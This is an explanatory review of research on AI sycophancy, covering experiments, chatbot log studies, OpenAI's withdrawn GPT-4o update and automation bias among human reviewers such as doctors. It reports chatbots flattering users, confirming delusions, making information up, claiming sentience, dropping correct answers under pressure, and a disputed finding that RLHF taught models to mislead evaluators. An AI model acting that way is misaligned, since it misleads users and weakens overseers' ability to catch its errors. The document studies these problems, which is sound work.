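*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two preregistered experiments on AI advice about quarrels, with 1,604 participants in total. In the first, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum's readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had not. Participants read an AI response that sided with either the poster or the readers. In the second experiment, participants discussed a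 real quarrel of their own with GPT-4o over eight exchanges. The researchers had instructed it to treat the participant's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite.

The table shows how far people with the agreeing AI differed from people with the disagreeing one, on scales from 1 to 7.

| | Imagined quarrel | Own quarrel |
|---|---|---|
| How right people felt they had been | 2.04 higher | 1.04 higher |
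| Willingness to apologise or make amends | 1.45 lower | 0.49 lower |

The effects were smaller for people's own quarrels, which they already knew a lot about and presumably had an opinion on. A warmer, chattier style made no difference to how right people felt in the first experiment, so friendliness alone doesn't explain the result. Cheng and colleagues also found that the agreeing AI was less likely to mention the other person in the quarrel or consider their point of view, so people missed the information most likely to change their minds, as they had in the number puzzle.

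Neither experiment included a neutral AI or a group without AI, so the 1.04-point difference could mean that the agreeing AI made people feel more right, that the disagreeing one made them feel less right, or both. In the second experiment, the researchers deliberately asked about ambiguous quarrels, so an AI told to call the user's behaviour morally unacceptable would have been unfair to some people. Some of the extra willingness to apologise may have come from people who had little to apologise for. The researchers measured what people intended to do and did not check whether anyone apologised.

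*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four language models. Brief conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while conversations with a disagreeable one did the reverse. The sycophantic chatbot also led people to rate themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. The researchers then separated two parts of sycophancy that usually occur together. Presenting facts for only one side made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, whereas validating people made the conversation more enjoyable. If this holds generally, an AI that stopped validating its users could still entrench their opinions by presenting one-sided facts.

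*Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) reports a smaller experiment in which 83 people discussed a topic with a chatbot that always opposed them, always supported them or gave both sides. Afterwards, 59% of those with the opposing chatbot had changed their opinion, compared with 33% for the supporting one and 31% for the balanced one. Only the difference between the opposing and balanced chatbots was statistically significant. These figures suggest that disagreement may account for much of the gap between agreeing and disagreeing AIs. This conclusion is tentative because each group had fewer than 30 people. Counting changes of opinion would also miss anyone who kept their opinion and became surer of it.

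### Compared with no AI at all

The largest experiment with a no-AI comparison points the other way. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,510 Americans ten decisions each from a set of 30. Some had right answers, such as working out a tax bill, while others depended on people's values, such as how much of $3 to send to a stranger. Participants first said which way they leaned. For each decision, the researchers randomly assigned them to decide straight away, chat for about three minutes with an ordinary chatbot, or chat with one instructed to help them feel confident in their leaning. Both chatbots ran on either GPT-4o or GPT-5.2.

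The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic by the researchers' measure, because 62% of the considerations it raised favoured the choice the participant was leaning towards. If that had pushed people further in their original direction, the choices of those leaning opposite ways would have moved apart. The table shows the gap between the two sides' average choices, in standard deviations.

| | Distance between the two sides |
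|---|---|
| No chat | 1.03 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 0.81 |
| Chatbot with extra sycophancy | 1.00 (not clearly different from no chat) |

Talking to the ordinary chatbot brought the two sides about a fifth closer together. But Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 experts in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, and 82% predicted that the chatbot would drive people apart. When the researchers scored the three yes-or-no decisions by how sure people were of their choice, the overall effect fell from about 0.21 to 0.13 standard deviations, still clearly above zero.

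Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation is that even a sycophantic chatbot supplies information. Someone who leans towards sending the stranger a generous amount has probably already thought of the reasons to be generous. If the chatbot repeats three of them and adds two reasons to keep the money, only those two may be new to her. Two results support this account. After talking to the ordinary chatbot, people's errors on the decisions with right answers were 0.12 standard deviations smaller. And across decisions, the share of supporting considerations was a better predictor of how far apart people ended up than flattery or agreement was.

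This also helps reconcile the experiment with the number puzzle. When a chatbot showed only sequences that fitted the player's guess, nothing she saw could prove her wrong. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, 38% of the considerations the ordinary chatbot raised went against the participant. With extra sycophancy, the share fell to 23% and the moderating effect almost disappeared.

The ordinary chatbot made people more confident that they had chosen well, by 0.14 standard deviations on decisions with right answers and 0.12 on the rest. It also reduced errors, so some of the added confidence was justified. These averages cannot show whether confidence rose too much, because errors and confidence were measured on different scales. The more sycophantic chatbot raised confidence further and seems to have reduced errors less, although the difference in errors was not significant in every analysis.

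The decisions were mostly about money and probability, which have little to do with most people's identity or self-image. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that the result might reverse for decisions that do involve identity or self-image, such as those in a family quarrel.

### How much agreement people want

Researchers disagree about whether users like sycophancy, but some compared an agreeable AI with one that opposes the user, while others compared it with an ordinary chatbot, which is already fairly agreeable. For example, Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models on 2,000 cases from a Reddit forum in which readers had condemned the poster. On average, the models cleared the poster of blame in 51% of those cases.

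Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, made both comparisons. They created four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: one with no special instruction, two instructed to be agreeable (one more strongly than the other), and an "objective" one that weighed claims on their merits and held its position unless the user gave it a good reason to change. In their first study, 200 people each discussed three policy proposals with one version and rated it on five-point scales.

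| Study | The more agreeable AI was compared with | Ratings of the more agreeable AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, own quarrels | An AI that condemned the user's actions | Quality 9% higher, willingness to use again 13% higher |
| Rathje and colleagues | A disagreeable AI | Preferred |
| Naveed and Fain | An objective AI | Respect 0.7 to 0.8 points higher, satisfaction about 0.5 |
| Naveed and Fain | An ordinary chatbot | No clear difference |
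| Conlon and Schwardmann | An ordinary chatbot | Usefulness 0.07 points lower, enjoyment 0.03 lower (out of 5) |

People thus prefer an agreeable chatbot to one that challenges them, but they don't want more agreement than ordinary chatbots already give. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that companies may have already tuned their products to the level users like best. If so, companies would have little reason to make their chatbots either more or less sycophantic.

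The objective version's low ratings are a problem for developers, because it was by far the most reliable under pressure. Naveed and Fain had each version answer questions about common misconceptions while a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer. By the end, the objective version was right 82% of the time, the ordinary one 60% and the most sycophantic one 9%. On exam questions without any pressure, all four versions got 53% or 54% right, so the instructions affected whether the model kept its answers under pressure but not its underlying accuracy. But the instructions changed the AI's tone as well as how often it disagreed, and participants may have disliked the objective version's tone more than its honesty. They were also discussing policy proposals, and never saw any version defend or abandon a factual answer.

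Users don't seem to recognise sycophancy as bias. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people used words like "objective" and "fair" about as often for the agreeing AI as for the disagreeing one. Rathje and colleagues' participants regarded the sycophantic chatbot as unbiased and the disagreeable one as highly biased. Someone who mistakes agreement for an independent second opinion makes the same mistake as the player who takes 8-10-12 for a random draw.

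### Slanted help with writing

Writing assistants can slant what people write without discussing their opinions. In an early experiment, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some of them used a writing assistant built on GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, which the researchers had set up to suggest text favouring one side. The assistant shifted both the opinions in people's posts and the views they gave in a survey afterwards. Accepting suggestions to save effort could explain the shift in the posts, but it explains the shift in the survey less easily, because people answered the survey without the assistant.

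Today's chatbots slant their feedback on writing towards what the user seems to want to hear. Naveed and Fain compared GPT-5.4-mini's feedback on the same arguments, poems and mathematical work with and without a remark from the user. Leaving out ties, the feedback was more positive in 95% of comparisons when the user had written "I really like" the piece, and in only 2% when the remark was "I really dislike" it. Telling the model to judge independently changed these figures to 65% and 7%, which reduced the slant but did not remove it.

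Naveed and Fain's second study found no sign that slanted feedback led to worse writing. The 198 participants drafted two emails, one about receiving the wrong headphones and one about noisy neighbours, and revised them after at least two rounds of feedback from one of the four versions. The emails improved by about 0.3 points on a five-point scale, and their final quality did not clearly differ between versions. Compared with the ordinary chatbot, the other versions probably changed quality by no more than about 0.2 points in either direction. People with the objective version added about 15 words to their drafts, compared with 7 to 9 for the others, so they seem to have acted on more criticism without writing noticeably better emails.

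However, a sycophantic AI has little to hide when the task is a complaint about headphones, and the grader was also an AI. Sycophancy may do more harm in harder tasks. Naveed and Fain cite a 2026 experiment by Bo and others in which sycophantic help could keep novices from correcting their misconceptions in a technical task.

### Political views without an instruction to persuade

The experiments that measured how far AIs can move political opinions used AIs instructed to persuade. Most people who discuss politics with a chatbot use one without that instruction. According to Conlon and Schwardmann's summary of Rathje and colleagues' experiments, standard models had no effect on attitudes towards four highly polarised issues, while explicitly sycophantic and disagreeable versions sometimes changed them. The large effects of AIs instructed to persuade therefore can't be assumed to apply to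 ordinary political conversations.

Naveed and Fain's participants discussed proposals for stronger content moderation on social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. People changed their rating of the proposal in about 37% of discussions, and this share was similar for all four versions. The study had no comparison group that rated the proposals twice without a conversation, so we can't tell how many of these people would have changed their rating anyway.

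The direction of the changes did depend on the version. People who used the objective chatbot moved 0.36 points further towards disagreeing with the proposals than people who used the ordinary one. All three proposals call for a change that many people find attractive at first, so an AI that points out weaknesses would tend to lower support for them. An instruction to be accurate can thus move political views in one direction, even though it mentions no political goal. Researchers would need to test proposals that most people initially oppose to find out whether the objective version reduces support in general or argues against whatever the user thinks.

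Confidence also fell more often in discussions with the objective version (13.9%) than with the ordinary chatbot (3.6%), although the evidence for a difference across all four versions was borderline after correction for the number of tests. On average, confidence still rose by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale, with no clear difference between versions. Putting an opinion into words for a few minutes might have had the same effect, so this experiment can't show how much of the increase came from the AI.

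## What records of real chatbot use show

In the experiments, researchers chose the topic and often told the AI how to behave. In everyday use, people bring their own worries and theories to a chatbot and can return to it every night for months. Most of the evidence about this kind of use comes from conversation logs.

Chat logs are poor evidence about confidence. In ordinary use, people don't rate how sure they are before and after reading a chatbot's reply, so a log can't show whether their confidence moved towards the AI's stated confidence. Changes of belief are slightly easier to find, because people sometimes write that they have changed their minds. But they seldom write what they believed beforehand, and the log doesn't record a change of mind that happens the next day.

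### What people ask about

Surveys suggest that personal use is common, though the figures depend heavily on the question asked. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) cites nationally representative surveys in which 24% of American adults reported using chatbots for mental health and 16% had used AI for social companionship. Among American teenagers, 13% reported using generative AI for emotional support in one survey, while 52% reported regularly using AI for companionship in another. An estimated 8% of UK adults use AI for emotional purposes every week. These figures don't show whether the AI changed anyone's beliefs.

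Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) gives a more detailed count from the company's own chatbot logs. Anthropic sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and kept one per user, which left about 639,000. An automated classifier identified about 6% of these as conversations in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. Of that 6%, 27% were about health and wellness, 26% careers, 12% relationships and 11% personal finance.

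The share of users who ever ask Claude for such advice is probably well above 6%, because the study looked at only one conversation per user. It also left out requests for general information, so a question about flu symptoms would not count as health advice. Politics was not among the nine topics, although most of the persuasion experiments were about politics.

The classifier labeled Claude sycophantic in 9% of the advice conversations, using criteria such as whether Claude held its position and praised ideas in proportion to their merit. The rate was 25% for relationships and 38% for spirituality. It was 18% when users pushed back and 9% when they didn't. This resembles the experiment in which chatbots gave up right answers under pressure from a simulated user, but here the topic may explain part of the difference, since people pushed back most often when discussing relationships.

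Anthropic acknowledges that transcripts can't show whether Claude changed anyone's mind. A person who asks Claude whether to leave her job and then leaves may have decided before she asked. In 22% of cases, people mentioned that they had also sought help elsewhere, such as from family, friends or professionals.

### How often Claude confirmed false beliefs

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of how a chatbot might distort people's beliefs in ordinary use. Researchers at Anthropic and the University of Toronto examined 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment", which they define as a person coming to hold less accurate beliefs, make value judgments that aren't really their own, or act against their values.

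To protect users' privacy, the researchers had AI models read the conversations. A small model first removed conversations that had almost no relevance to the question, such as routine coding, or in which the user had malicious aims. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest from "none" to "severe". The table shows the ratings for what the researchers call reality distortion potential, with rates from Anthropic's summary of the study.

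| Rating | What Claude did | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | Flattered the user or left a minor error uncorrected | About 1 in 60 conversations |
| Moderate | Validated a questionable belief or gave biased information | About 1 in 245 |
| Severe | Confirmed a delusional belief or made information up | About 1 in 1,300 |

Claude more often distorted reality by agreeing with users than by inventing things. The next most common problem was false precision, in which Claude gave specific answers to questions nobody could answer. Similar overconfidence misled people in the laboratory, although this study of real use did not measure how sure Claude's answers made users feel. The most common subject was what someone else was thinking or feeling. Claude has only the user's account of a partner or colleague, so it has little basis for judging them confidently.

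About 7,200 conversations had a moderate or severe rating. The researchers also looked for signs that users had adopted a distorted belief, such as writing "you've opened my eyes" or ending a relationship because of it. They found such signs in 0.048% of all conversations:

1,500,000 × 0.00048 = 720

That is about one for every ten conversations with a moderate or severe rating. This ratio doesn't measure how often Claude persuades people when it confirms a false belief. Some of these users may already have been certain that their neighbours were spying on them, and wanted only to hear it confirmed. Other users may have come to believe something false without writing anything that revealed it. Sharma and colleagues consider their estimate a likely lower bound because of such cases, but the classifier could also have counted an old belief or a polite remark as a change of mind.

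The check on the classifier was fairly lenient. More than 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's rating, but the scale had only four levels, so a program that rated every conversation "mild" would meet that standard on all conversations except those the human rated severe. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the rates as precise. They also analyzed each conversation separately, so they could not tell whether a user later returned with the same theory or dropped it.

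The rates vary widely by topic. Around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three kinds of disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of all use. The average across all Claude conversations is therefore a poor estimate of the risk to someone who uses Claude mainly to discuss a failing marriage.

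### Well-rated conversations and a withdrawn update

Users gave more favourable ratings than usual to conversations that might distort their beliefs. Sharma and colleagues applied the same classifiers to more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment had a higher share of thumbs up than the rest. The share was below average when users seemed to have acted against their own values, for example by sending a message Claude had drafted and then regretting it, but it was still above average when they seemed to have adopted a false belief.

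That makes sense, because people who regret a message know something went wrong, while people who have adopted a false belief think they have learned something. It also fits the laboratory finding that people see an agreeing AI as fair. But the ratings come only from people who chose to press a button, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more accurate reply to the same question.

The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but Claude may not have been getting worse. As models make fewer simple mistakes, users complain about them less, so emotional conversations can make up a larger share of the feedback even if they haven't become more common.

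Training a model to earn thumbs up could make it more sycophantic. Sharma and colleagues tested this with a preference model, a program that scores possible replies during training. They wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering replies and generated 32 replies to each. Selecting the replies that scored highest made disempowering ones neither much more nor much less common, so this part of Anthropic's training did not strongly encourage the problem or correct it.

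On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. It began withdrawing the update on 28 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

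OpenAI's tests before the release had mostly looked good. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy at the time. It released the update largely because the small number of users who had tried it seemed to like it.

This seems to conflict with the experiments in which people did not prefer a more sycophantic chatbot to an ordinary one. But the update also aimed to improve the model's memory and give it more recent information, so users may have liked it despite the flattery, and they had tried it only briefly. OpenAI did not publish the test results. It describes its explanation of the cause as an early assessment, and no outsider has confirmed that explanation.

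The withdrawal shows that a company can release a much more sycophantic model without meaning to. OpenAI published no measurements of people's beliefs, so we can't tell from the withdrawal how the model affected them. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement, mentions that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week but does not report how many of them received sycophantic replies.

### Logs from people with delusions

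The most detailed logs come from people who believe a chatbot harmed them. Moore and colleagues collected 391,562 messages from 19 such users, some of whom had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with a chatbot within months. Nine of the logs involved pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel, and nine included discussions of whether AI is sentient.

The researchers listed 28 things a user or chatbot might do in a message and had a Gemini model look for them. According to its labels, the chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of their messages and claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21.2%. The users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of theirs.

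These percentages are rough. To check the labels, people read 560 messages, half flagged by the model and half drawn at random, and disagreed with the model on 22% of them. If all those disagreements were about flagged messages, 44% of the flags were wrong. When two researchers read every message flagged as expressing violent thoughts, they confirmed only 82 of 133. They corrected that count by hand, but could not do the same for labels that applied to tens of thousands of messages.

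The paper's most quoted finding is that most of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic. The paper gives the share as more than 80% in one place and more than 70% in another. Both figures include messages in which the chatbot summed up what the user had written to show that it understood, which is normal in a helpful conversation. Moore and colleagues had no logs from unharmed users for comparison, so we can't tell how unusual either figure is.

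The study also can't show how common chatbot-related delusions are, because the participants volunteered, many of them through a support group, and the researchers left out logs with no sign of delusion. The researchers also had no medical diagnoses for the participants, and they can't tell what would have happened to these people without a chatbot.

But long logs can show a belief developing, which single conversations rarely do. One participant started by using a chatbot to write fiction and ended up believing that it was a sentient version of a fictional character. In this case, the belief seems to have formed during the conversations. Laboratory studies, in which people discuss a policy or a quarrel for a few minutes, show nothing like this. *DelusionEval* (2026), which introduces a test of how chatbots behave with delusional users, notes that general collections of chat logs miss the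 long conversations and emotional subjects involved in such cases.

Moore and colleagues also found that when either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as it was otherwise. Affectionate messages may keep people talking, but people who are already attached to a chatbot are also likely to be affectionate and to stay longer. Researchers can't separate these two explanations using the logs.

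### What the developers' percentages count

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that about 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. This is close to the 0.076% of Claude conversations in which the AI confirmed a delusion or made something up, but OpenAI was estimating how many users show possible signs of an emergency, not how often the AI responds in these ways.

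| Source | What it counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Weekly users with possible signs of an emergency related to psychosis or mania | 0.07% |
| OpenAI | Messages with such signs | 0.01% |
| Sharma and colleagues | Conversations in which Claude confirmed a delusional belief or made information up | 0.076% |
| Sharma and colleagues | Conversations with signs that the user adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% |

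OpenAI's figures describe the users' condition, regardless of how ChatGPT replied. Some people have psychosis or mania without ever using a chatbot, so the 0.07% is not the share of users whom ChatGPT made ill. The figure may also leave out many people with chatbot-related delusions, because OpenAI classes isolated delusions as a less severe sign than psychosis or mania. Someone convinced that he has overturned modern physics may otherwise seem well.

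Rare conditions are also hard to count, as OpenAI points out. If its detector wrongly flagged one in every 2,000 users without symptoms, those mistakes alone would amount to about 0.05% of users, or most of the reported 0.07%. The detector will also miss some users who do have symptoms, and outsiders can't check how far the two kinds of error offset each other.

OpenAI's report gave no number of users. Irina Raicu, who directs the Internet Ethics program at the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, notes that the company's chief executive had recently put ChatGPT's weekly users at 800 million. Multiplying that by 0.07% gives about 560,000 people, but this estimate is at least as uncertain as the percentage, and it is not a count of people harmed by a chatbot.

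OpenAI also reported that its latest version of GPT-5 handled these conversations better. Clinicians who rated replies to difficult mental health conversations found 39% fewer undesirable replies from it than from GPT-4o. Their ratings are more informative than the company's automated scores, although OpenAI recruited the clinicians, and pairs of them agreed on only 71% to 77% of replies. Better replies should help people who are losing touch with reality, but the ratings didn't measure whether anyone's beliefs became more accurate.

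### Following the same people

To find out whether chatbots change people's beliefs over months, researchers would have to measure the same people's beliefs before, during and after those months. The logs from the 19 users cover long periods, but nobody measured their beliefs at the start. Moore and colleagues also cite a review of psychiatrists' case notes that found 38 patients who indicated that a chatbot may have harmed their mental health. Case notes come from clinicians, but they cover only people who had already sought treatment.

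Randomised trials of sustained use avoid some of these problems. Sharma and colleagues cite two from 2025, by Kirk and others and by Luettgau and others. Neither found clear long-term benefits to people's mental health or well-being. The title of Luettgau's paper also states that people readily follow personal advice from AI. But well-being is a poor guide to the accuracy of people's beliefs, since a person can feel the same after months with a chatbot and still have become much surer of something false.

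## What the findings mean for people who check AI output

Many organisations have a person approve an AI's decisions before anyone acts on them. This check is useful only if the reviewer tends to doubt the AI when it is wrong, so her doubt has to come partly from something other than the AI, such as her training or knowledge of the case. Suppose an AI gets 20% of its decisions wrong and the reviewer misses a quarter of those errors. Then 5% of all decisions are wrong and approved (0.20 × 0.25). If the AI sounds so sure that she misses three-quarters of its errors, the figure rises to 15%.

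### How fewer doubts let more errors through

Suppose the AI makes 100 decisions, 20 of them wrong, and the reviewer passes a case to a senior colleague whenever she is less than 75% sure about it. All the numbers are invented.

| | She doesn't see the AI's stated confidence | She sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Cases she escalates | 40 | 13 |
| Errors among them | 15 | 5 |
| Errors she approves | 5 | 15 |
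| Share of approved cases that are wrong | 8% | 17% |
| Share of escalated cases that are wrong | 38% | 38% |

She now misses 15 errors instead of 5, but her colleague would have trouble noticing. He still finds an error in about three of every eight cases she sends him, and she sends fewer, which looks like efficiency. To discover the problem, someone would have to recheck a random sample of the cases she approved.

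By her own rule, the change is bad overall, even though fewer escalations save time. If she escalates at anything below 75%, she must think a one-in-four chance of catching an error is worth an escalation, so an approved error is four times as bad as an escalation. With that weighting, the combined burden of escalations and errors rises from 60 (40 + 5 × 4) to 73 (13 + 15 × 4). The change would help only if an approved error were less than 2.7 times as bad as an escalation.

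If the AI made her surer of every case by the same amount, she could solve the problem by escalating cases when her confidence is below, for example, 85% instead of 75%. That wouldn't work if the AI made her surest of the cases it got wrong. The income-guessing results don't show which is more likely. The experiments on stated confidence didn't count escalations, so the fall from 40 to 13 is only an illustration.

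### What Article 14 asks for

The European Union's AI Act calls this problem automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what an automated system recommends. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems, including many of those used in hiring, lending, education and policing, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override the output and stop the system.

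The first of these duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law has postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the duties for high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for AI that forms part of products with their own safety rules.

Article 14 doesn't set a share of errors that overseers must catch, and overseers can be aware of a bias without resisting it. The article is stricter about systems that identify people at a distance, such as by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses. This is closer to a real second check, but two people who both see "98% match" may be wrong for the same reason.

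### Doctors given wrong answers

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan in summer 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult GPT-4o's recommendations. For a random half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. About 70% of the doctors in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

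Doctors shown the planted errors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning and the others scored 84.9%, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. Only half the cases contained errors, so if the two groups did equally well on the rest, the gap on the cases with errors would be about 28 points. The course didn't fully protect the doctors from the errors, but the study had no untrained group, so we can't tell whether it helped.

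The trial also had no group without AI, so some of the gap may reflect the loss of good advice rather than harm from bad advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) offers a way to separate the two. Thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant followed every consultation, but the doctors could see its suggestions in only some of them.

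When the assistant was wrong, the doctors' first diagnosis matched its suggestion in 55.8% of consultations where they could see it and 38.8% where they couldn't. Much of the apparent blind agreement would therefore have happened anyway, because doctors and AI often make the same mistake. The 17-point difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09). Seeing the suggestions also raised the share of consultations in which the doctor's list of up to three diagnoses included the right one, from 62.3% to 74.6%. The research team included someone from the company that makes the assistant.

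*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) has the best data on shared mistakes. In the study, 46 dermatology doctors each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They then saw an AI's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

From the published counts we can work out what happened to the AI's mistakes.

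| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 644 | 92 |
| Doctor right at first | 473 (73%) | 48 (52%) |
| Doctor right at the end | 577 (90%) | 31 (34%) |

The doctors' first answers were right on 48 of the 92 questions the AI got wrong. If their mistakes had been independent of the AI's, they would have been right on about 65. They then gave up 17 of their 48 correct answers. So the doctors lost about as many chances to correct the AI because they found the same questions hard as because they deferred to it. Oversight that deals only with deference would not reduce the mistakes they share with the AI.

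The sources strongly influenced who gave in. When the AI was wrong and the doctor right, doctors who thought at least one source supported the AI kept their own answer in only 8 of 23 cases, compared with 23 of 25 for doctors who saw no support. But Chanda and colleagues did not vary the sources at random, and a doctor who already finds an answer convincing may judge its sources generously, even though the instructions were to rate the two separately. Trusting an answer with good sources was also usually sensible, since the AI was right on 93% of the questions for which most raters saw support and 66% of the others.

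Explanations may not help doctors catch errors either. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. Some worked alone, while others saw a GPT-4 diagnosis on its own, in a list of five possibilities, or with step-by-step reasoning. Only those shown the reasoning were clearly more accurate than those working alone, by 12.2 percentage points.

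The paper concludes that the reasoning helped radiologists identify the AI's errors. But when both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists gave the AI's diagnosis about as often with step-by-step reasoning (30.4% of cases) as with little or no explanation (30.6%). The AI was also right more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases, compared with 75% for the plain diagnosis and 65% for the first item in the list), so better advice may explain much of the gain. When the AI's first choice was wrong, radiologists did worst with the lists, giving that choice in 63% to 80% of cases, perhaps because a list looks as if someone has already considered the alternatives.

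Experience partly protects people from wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment by Dratsch and others, in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a pretend AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among the least experienced and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which would have built trust. Similarly, students who had learned that an assistant was usually right were easier to mislead when it made a rare mistake.

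### Does training make wrong answers more convincing?

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), an influential paper, reported that training with human ratings taught AIs to make wrong answers look right, which would make reviewers' jobs harder. The researchers compared two small models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), with rewards based on human judgments or designed to imitate them. For one model, 35 people read its choice between two answers to a question about a long text, along with its argument, and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. For the other, ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a program worked.

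After training, the evaluators approved more of the models' output, though the output was barely more accurate. The share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41% to 65% in one version of the reading task and from 47% to 70% in another. The share of wrong programs they accepted rose by 18 percentage points. The evaluators were often confident in these mistakes, but Wen and colleagues warn against treating their confidence ratings as true probabilities, because the study's bonus scheme discouraged people from choosing 50%.

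These results now look doubtful. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found bugs in the code that they think may explain much of the effect (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*). For example, the training process cut off part of many programming problems before giving them to the model. A model that gets only part of a problem has little chance of learning to solve it, so learning to produce answers that look right is the easier way to earn a reward. When they corrected the bugs in one of the three set-ups, they found no evidence for the original claim, but they did not rerun the other two.

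Wen and colleagues' figures are no longer good evidence of how much ordinary training makes it harder for people to check a model's output. However, Chandna and colleagues do not dispute the general idea that a model rewarded for human approval has an incentive to mislead people. Leng's finding that reward models often favour confident answers, right or wrong, fits that idea.

### When a less accurate AI helps more

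An AI's confidence can also help reviewers decide which answers to check. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Li and Steyvers (2025) calculate how much this helps. Suppose a person is right 55% of the time and an AI is right 66% of the time, but the AI's confidence is unrelated to whether it is right. The best the person can do is copy every AI answer and be right 66% of the time.

Another AI is right only 55% of the time, but it is always confident when right and unsure when wrong. She can copy its confident answers and use her own for the rest:

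0.55 + 0.45 × 0.55 = 80%

The less accurate AI is the better partner because it shows her which answers need her attention. Real confidence never separates answers this neatly. Wherever she draws the line below which she stops trusting the AI, some right answers will fall below it and some wrong ones above it. If a is the AI's accuracy, h is hers, and m and w are the shares of the AI's right and wrong answers that fall below the line, then:

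joint accuracy = a × (1 − m) + h × [a × m + (1 − a) × w]

The first part counts the right answers she copies from the AI, and the second counts those she gets right herself after setting the AI's answer aside. The best place for the line is the level of confidence at which she and the AI are equally likely to be right.

Li and Steyvers tested the idea on 110 people, who watched moving dots and judged which of four colours was most common. Participants answered, saw a simulated AI's answer and confidence, and could then change their answer. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five AIs, which differed in accuracy and in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones (AUC). On their own, participants were right 55% of the time. The table's predictions come from putting that figure into the formula with the best possible line.

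| AI's accuracy | AI's AUC | Predicted joint accuracy | Observed joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 66% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 71% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 76% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 82% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 77% | 78% |

The AI that was right only 55% of the time led to better decisions than three of the four AIs that were right 66% of the time. People also came fairly close to making the best possible use of its confidence numbers. They could learn what those numbers meant because they were told the right answer after each of 100 rounds, but few reviewers get feedback that quickly.

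Today's chatbots are also far from an AUC of 0.99. Among the models Kumaran tested without step-by-step reasoning, the best score for stated confidence was 0.68. Even at that score, the formula gives a joint accuracy of about 68% with an AI that is right 66% of the time, only 2 points better than copying all the AI's answers. In *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage*, a language model predicted which patients would develop a dangerous complication after bleeding around the brain. Its confidence averaged about 74 out of 100 when it was right and 73 when it was wrong.

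The formula also assumes that the person's mistakes are independent of the AI's, which the dermatology results contradict. It further assumes that she knows how accurate she is. If working with an AI has made her more confident than her accuracy justifies, she will set the line too high and overrule the AI too often.

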